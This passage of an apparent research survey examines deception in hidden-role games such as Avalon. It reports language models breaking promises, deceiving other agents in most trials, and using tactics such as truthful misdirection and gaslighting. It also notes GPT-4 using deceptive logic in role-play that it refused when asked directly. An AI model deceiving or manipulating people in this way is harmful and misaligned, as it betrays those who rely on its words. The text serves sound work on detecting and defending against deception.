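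*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a simpler victim, a program that learns by trying its options and favours those it is still uncertain about. The deceiver misleads the victim through its own legal moves, without tampering with the victim's rewards. This reliably benefits the deceiver in games whose payoffs meet certain conditions, but the victim reasons no more deeply in games that do not meet them. Reasoning more deeply than the victim is therefore not enough for a deceiver to benefit, and the poker example shows that it is not always necessary.

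*When Agents Lie* (2026) found that every language model it tested broke almost none of its promises in some games and almost all of them in others. Before breaking a promise, a model had usually described doing so in its private plan.

In one of its games, Diners, five copies of the same model chose what to order. Llama agents broke their promises in 98.4 per cent of trials and earned 2.99 on average, while GPT agents broke theirs in 96.7 per cent and earned 2.00, the equilibrium payoff. The GPT agents all eventually ordered the expensive meal every round. By then their promises probably misled nobody, so counting broken promises is not enough to measure deception as the four conditions define it.

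Agents may deceive less when others know that deception is possible. *Four Bridges* (2026) put language models in a game where one agent has private information that could keep the others out of a deadly room. The models deceived the other agents 73 per cent of the time on average. When the others knew that one agent was informed, but not which one, deception fell in six of eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

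This resembles the deterrence in the ultimatum game, but scepticism also did harm when the informed agent was honest. When that agent shared what it knew, the proportion of runs in which another agent entered the deadly room fell only from 95 to 81 per cent. At least one agent usually challenged the warning, and those that challenged it entered the room about twice as often as those that did not.

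## Games with hidden traitors: cooperating when some speakers lie

The receiver in the ultimatum game could protect itself by refusing to deal with a suspicious partner, but players of the board game Avalon lose if they never agree on whom to trust. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version, which has three loyal players and two traitors. The traitors know each other, while an ordinary loyal player knows only their own role.

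In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and all five players vote on it openly. If most approve, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Loyal players must choose success, but a single traitor can make the mission fail. The loyal side wins after three successful missions. The traitors win after three failed missions, or if the players reject five proposals in a row.

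### What a failed mission reveals

Nora is loyal. Before the first mission, the traitors could be any two of Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve. These four players form six equally likely pairs, and each player is in three of them, so Nora gives each a 0.5 probability of being a traitor.

Ben and Cal go on the first mission, and it fails. Suppose that traitors sabotage every mission they join, and that the players learn only whether a mission failed. The failure rules out Dee and Eve as the pair of traitors. Ben and Cal are each in three of the five remaining pairs, so each is now a traitor with probability 0.6. Dee and Eve are each in two, so the probability for each of them is 0.4.

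Nora would have learned much more from a success. If traitors always sabotage, a success would prove that Ben and Cal are loyal, so Dee and Eve must be the traitors. A traitor who foresees this inference lets the first mission succeed. If Ben does so, Nora becomes certain that he is loyal and picks him and Cal for the next team, where he can sabotage the mission. The traitors can let one mission succeed and still win, because they need only three failures in five missions. When the second mission fails, none of Nora's six possible pairs of traitors fits both results. Like the defended receiver whose tests had ruled out every type of sender, she knows only that her assumptions were wrong.

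She would do better to allow for traitors who sometimes choose not to sabotage a mission. Let *s* be the probability that a traitor sabotages a mission, with each traitor deciding independently. Ben and Cal's mission succeeds with probability 1 if both are loyal, 1 − *s* if one is a traitor, and (1 − *s*)² if both are. She can then use Bayes' rule to calculate each player's probability of being a traitor.

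| *s* | Ben or Cal, after a failure | Dee or Eve, after a failure | Ben or Cal, after a success | Dee or Eve, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Nora should conclude almost the same thing from a failure whatever the traitors' habits are, but what she should conclude from a success depends heavily on *s*. She has to guess *s*, and if she guesses too high, she will trust Ben too much.

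Traitors also have to coordinate with each other. Under the standard rules, the players learn how many team members chose failure. If Ben and Cal are both traitors and both choose failure, they expose themselves, but if neither does, the mission succeeds. They want exactly one of them to choose failure, but they cannot discuss this in front of the others. If each decides by tossing a coin, this happens half the time.

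### Equilibrium search without listening

Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole, a program that combines deductions like Nora's with a search for an equilibrium. It plays the full game, which has two special roles. Merlin is a loyal player who knows who the traitors are. If the loyal side wins three missions, a traitor called the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin, and a correct guess wins the game for the traitors. Each of the 10 possible pairs of traitors leaves three candidates for Merlin and two for the Assassin, so the roles can be assigned in 60 ways.

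DeepRole gives each assignment *r* the probability

P(*r* | *h*) ∝ P(*r*) · *C*(*h*, *r*) · Π π*ᵢ*(*h*, *r*),

where *h* is the public history and π*ᵢ* is the probability that player *i* would have acted this way under that assignment. *C* is 1 if the assignment is logically possible given the history and 0 if it is not. The formula needs *C* because the program works out each player's probability separately. After Ben and Cal's failed mission, it would assume that a loyal Ben had chosen success, and likewise a loyal Cal, and could leave some probability on both being loyal. When the researchers removed this check, the program played worse.

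DeepRole computes the values of π using counterfactual regret minimisation. It plays a situation against itself many times, tracks how much better each player would have done with each alternative action, and makes the better actions more likely. This is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with opposed interests, but not in a game with five players. Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, so DeepRole searches only part of the way to the end of the game and uses 45 neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning from there.

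DeepRole learned entirely by playing against itself, then played Avalon with people on a website for the game. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won, depending on who that player was.

| Fifth player | With four copies of DeepRole | With four people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| A person | 38.8% | 48.1% |

The 60.0 per cent comes from only 80 games and has a standard error of 5.5 points, about half of DeepRole's advantage when playing with people. The human players also knew which players were programs.

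Avalon players spend much of a game accusing each other and defending themselves, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote chat messages, so it did not have to detect lies in conversation. Using only proposals, votes and mission results, it did better than the average person on the site. When it was loyal and three missions failed, it was often because it had not identified the traitors.

### Rewarding a traitor for looking innocent

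DeepRole's traitors hide only as far as hiding helps them win. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) instead rewarded deception directly in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. In the main version of their game, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier cuts down trees. Blue soldiers cannot see which team anyone else is on, and nobody can speak, so blue soldiers have to judge the others by how they move and where they shoot.

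Before the red soldier takes an action *a*, it estimates how much the action would change an observer's belief that it is red:

*F* = π(*a* | red) / Σ π(*a* | *z*) · P(*z*).

Here P(*z*) is the red soldier's estimate of the probability the observer assigns to the soldier being on team *z*, and π(*a* | *z*) is the probability that a soldier on that team would take action *a*. The observer's new belief is the old one multiplied by *F*. During training, the red soldier receives a bonus of −0.5 log *F*, which is positive if the action makes it look less red.

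Suppose the observer gives a 0.2 probability to the soldier being red. A red soldier would fire east with probability 0.5, and any other soldier with probability 0.05. If the soldier fires east, *F* is about 3.6, so the observer's belief that it is red rises to 0.71 and the soldier loses 0.64. A red soldier would walk away with probability 0.1, and any other soldier with probability 0.3. If the soldier walks away, the belief falls to 0.08 and the soldier gains 0.48. Winning the game is worth 10, so the bonus can influence the soldier's choices without replacing its main goal.

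The probabilities π depend on the situation the observer thinks the soldier is in. Shooting the general gives the red soldier away only if the observer knows the general is there. The soldier must therefore estimate what the observer believes about what the soldier can see. An observer who is already certain generates no bonus, because *F* is then 1 and nothing the soldier does will change the observer's mind.

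Aitchison and colleagues report that the bonus made red soldiers better at deceiving the others and improved their results in the game. After training, the researchers discard the part of the program that predicts other soldiers' beliefs. The red soldiers keep the behaviour they learned from those predictions but no longer make them explicitly.

### Thinking twice before speaking

Language models let researchers study the talking as well, but the first results were poor. In *From Text to Tactic*, a 2023 benchmark, ChatGPT won 22.2 per cent of its games on the loyal side against traitors that followed simple rules, while a loyal player that also followed simple rules won 38.2 per cent.

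Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, tried to improve such players with a method called ReCon, short for recursive contemplation. Before an agent speaks, it goes through four steps:

1. It guesses every player's role from the game so far.
2. It thinks privately about the situation and drafts a statement.
3. It asks how each of the other roles, loyal and traitor, would take the draft.
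4. It revises both its thoughts and the statement.

The third step matters most for a player with a secret. In one game, a Merlin using ordinary step-by-step reasoning objected to a team by announcing that he was Merlin and knew the team included a traitor. The Assassin would then have known whom to name. With ReCon, Merlin expressed doubts about the suspicious player without revealing how he knew.

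When both sides used ordinary reasoning, the loyal side won 15.0 per cent of games and the traitors won 85.0 per cent. When both used ReCon, the loyal side won 19.4 per cent and the traitors 70.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. But the second pair of figures adds up to only 90 per cent, because the traitors' share fell by 14.4 points while the loyal side's rose by 4.4. The results of the missing 10 per cent of games could change the comparison.

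The 2023 models also missed inferences that experienced players make immediately. Percival, a loyal player, knows that two players are Merlin and the traitor Morgana, but not which is which. If one of them proposes a team that includes both, the proposer must be Morgana, because Merlin would not knowingly send a traitor on a mission. A language model playing Percival did not make this inference.

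### Tactics that mislead with the truth

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 statements from 250 simulated games for training lie detectors. They removed Merlin and the other special roles and made one loyal player the Investigator. After each mission, the other four players each make a statement. The Investigator then speaks and names the players it suspects.

Language models, mainly GPT-5.2, wrote the statements to fit assigned tactics. Saad and colleagues drew the 37 tactics from theories of communication and philosophical work on lying, and sorted them by how the speaker treats the facts and what the speaker wants. Only loyal players use the 10 cooperative tactics, and only traitors use the 18 that exploit or undermine others. Either side can use the remaining nine, which are for self-defence. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of times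 each traitor-only tactic appears.

| The speaker | Example from a loyal player | Example from a traitor | Share of traitor-only tactics used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares accurate information | Evidence sharing | Truthful misdirection | 32% |
| Omits or emphasises facts | Hedging with probabilities | Misframing | 56% |
| Ignores whether it is true | Over-explaining | Technobabble | 4% |
| Says something false | Honest mistake | Gaslighting | 8% |

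In truthful misdirection, a traitor gives accurate details that distract from what matters. Loyal players sometimes say false things by mistake. A detector that only checked whether each sentence was true would miss most of the traitors' tactics and accuse some loyal players. The shares in this collection may not match how people lie, because GPT-5.2 chose the tactics from the second round onwards.

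Saad and colleagues combine the tactics with a model of the speaker's mind. For every round, the collection includes a written record of the Investigator's reasoning. For each of the other players, the Investigator

- explains their behaviour first on the assumption that they are loyal and then on the assumption that they are a traitor
- rates how suspicious they are on a scale of five levels
- describes what they believe
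- if they are in the top two levels of suspicion, also describes what they want the Investigator to believe, and why.

In one game, a two-person mission fails and a loyal player accuses one of the traitors, who deflects. The Investigator rates this traitor as strongly suspicious and infers that he expects the ambiguity to delay any action against him. Drawing this last inference only about strong suspects should limit the over-interpretation that made deep reasoners in the ultimatum game distrust innocent senders.

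GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of each record, one using an adapted form of ReCon, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them. At the end of the game, the chosen records named both traitors correctly in 93.2 per cent of games, compared with 16.7 per cent for random guessing. The selection raised this figure, because Claude could see the true roles and broke ties in favour of the record closer to them. But two people who did not know the roles made almost the same choices, so the records Claude chose also seem to have been better reasoned.

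Mission results alone identified the traitors in only 12 of the 250 games. In the other 238, a random choice among the remaining possible pairs would be right 28.9 per cent of the time, while the records were right 92.9 per cent. Saad and colleagues attribute the difference to the dialogue. But the Investigator also saw the proposals and votes, which the simulation generated by rules that depend on the players' roles. Under the published voting rule, for example, only a traitor can vote against the first team.

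### Language models as detectors and deceivers

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate the Investigator's records, then used reinforcement learning. They also trained one version to name each speaker's tactic. They tested the detectors on the other 25 games and on 20 games played by six people. The table shows how often each detector named both traitors and nobody else at the end of the game.

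| Detector | Simulated games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for reasoning | 24% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, asked for reasoning and tactics | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning (average of three runs) | 64% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | – |
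| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | – |
| Two names at random | 17% | 10% |

Each simulated game accounts for four percentage points, so the best trained detector beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only two games. The larger models did better in the 10 games that ended after three missions, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved nine and the trained detector solved seven. In the 10 games that lasted five missions, the trained detector solved eight and the larger models solved six and four. The trained detector also had the advantage of training on games from the same simulation.

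The choice of rewards made a large difference. Under the first set, a detector could get the maximum reward for its suspicion ratings by giving every player the highest one, and partial credit for a list of suspects that included both traitors and some loyal players. Under these rewards, the version trained on reasoning alone named about three suspects per round and solved 33 per cent of the simulated games. Under the second set, which rewarded rating traitors as more suspicious than loyal players, the same version solved 64 per cent.

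The human games are a harder test of whether a detector has learned to recognise lies in general. Saad and colleagues scored each round with F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of traitors caught. Training raised this score from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60, mainly because the detectors caught more traitors. Training did not reliably improve the final verdict. The detector that did best on simulated games solved seven of the 20 human games, while the untrained model solved eight with one prompt and four with the other. Saad and colleagues note that machine-written dialogue may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of human deception.

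The simulated games also give some evidence of how well language models deceive. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 78 per cent of GPT-5.2's dialogues matched their assigned tactics, compared with 45 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In later rounds, both models' rates were at least 87 per cent. The traitors' lines were good enough that even the best detectors failed to identify both traitors in more than a quarter of the games. This is a limited test of lying, though, because the traitors were not trying to fool a particular detector and could not adapt to what it said.

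Models can also deceive without an assigned tactic, as they did in the Four Bridges game. Saad and colleagues cite LieCraft, a 2026 test in which leading models deceived others when doing so served an objective. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe earlier work in which GPT-4 could work out how to mislead a burglar. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused to write deceptive content when asked directly, but used the same deceptive logic when playing a traitor in Avalon.

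### Does it help to model the speaker?

Piazza and Behzadan, in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, start from the finding that uncooperative agents can learn to sabotage a team through the messages they send. They propose theory of mind as a defence the team can use while it is working, in which listeners model the speaker instead of taking messages literally.

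The experiments with ReCon support this approach more directly than those with AVCORP. Wang and colleagues removed each step of their method in turn, including both steps that consider other players' minds, and the agents won less often every time. Saad and colleagues did not train a detector that gives a verdict without describing the players' beliefs, so we cannot tell from their results how much those descriptions help. They did measure the effect of naming tactics, which was a gain of eight points in the simulated games and a loss of five in the human ones, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

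Modelling the speaker has limits that better training would not remove. If Ben says "I am loyal", he gains from being believed whether or not it is true, so under the motive test Nora should ignore the statement. She can learn from what he says only if a traitor would find it harder to say the same thing or would lose more by saying it.

Alon and colleagues argue that the listener also cannot fully model a deceiver who reasons more deeply than the listener does. In Avalon, a traitor who knows that Nora looks for deflected accusations can stop deflecting them, just as Ben can let the first mission succeed. Training on examples of past lies therefore helps most against speakers who keep lying in the same ways.

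Even a shallow model can fail if the listener is wrong about what the speaker knows. Keller and Eisenmann describe a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate, but it often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. Later researchers fixed many such errors by stating that she could see through the bag, so the models seem to have mainly missed that fact rather than misunderstood beliefs.

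Better theory of mind helps deceivers too. *AI Deception (2025)*, a survey, describes it as supporting prediction, coordination and manipulation. *A ToM Inspired Agenda for AI Safety Research* suggests, as a conjecture to test, that defenders may still benefit more, because they only have to recognise hostile intent, while a manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it. The ReCon results provide some evidence for this, but the experiment with human suspects and detectives provides some evidence against it.

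### Choosing a team while still unsure

Finding the liars and choosing a good team are different problems. Suppose again that traitors always sabotage. After her mission with Ben and Cal fails, Nora goes on a second with Ben and Dee, which also fails. Four pairs of traitors remain possible: Ben and Cal, Ben and Dee, Ben and Eve, or Cal and Dee. The probability of being a traitor is 0.75 for Ben, 0.5 each for Cal and Dee, and 0.25 for Eve.

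If Nora had to name both traitors, she would have only a 25 per cent chance of being right. But if the next mission needs two people, she can go with Eve and have a 75 per cent chance of success.

Now suppose that a perfect lie detector could tell her whether Ben is a traitor. If he is, Eve is in one of the three remaining pairs, so a team with Eve has a 2/3 chance of success. If he is not, the traitors are Cal and Dee, and a team with Eve is certain to succeed. On average, her chance is

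0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75,

exactly what it was without the detector. Eve is a best choice in either case, so the information is worth nothing for this mission.

The same information is valuable for a three-person mission, where Nora has to leave out both traitors. With no further information, her chance of doing so is 0.25. With the detector, it is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The detector doubles her chance here but makes no difference in the other case, although it is equally accurate in both.

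The three-person mission also shows why separate suspicions about each player are not enough. A team of Nora, Dee and Eve has a 0.25 probability of containing no traitor, and so does a team of Nora, Ben and Eve, even though Ben is the most suspicious player. The team with Dee is safe only if the traitors are Ben and Cal, and the team with Ben is safe only if they are Cal and Dee. DeepRole avoids the mistake of judging players separately by keeping a probability for every complete assignment of roles.

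In AVCORP, every proposed team goes ahead regardless of the Investigator's judgement, so the scores measure only how well a detector identifies traitors. Heo and colleagues found with their kitchen agents that identifying the culprit is often not enough to repair the damage.

Merlin knows every traitor from the start, but he has to decide how much of this knowledge to use. If the loyal side wins three missions with probability *w* and the Assassin then identifies Merlin with probability *q*, the loyal side wins the game with probability *w*(1 − *q*). Suppose that when Merlin gives no help, *w* is 0.5 and the Assassin has to guess among the three loyal players, so *q* is 1/3. The loyal side then wins a third of the time. If Merlin openly names the traitors, *w* might rise to 1, but *q* would also be 1 and the loyal side would always lose. If careful hints raised *w* to 0.8 and *q* to 0.5,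 the loyal side would win 40 per cent of the time.
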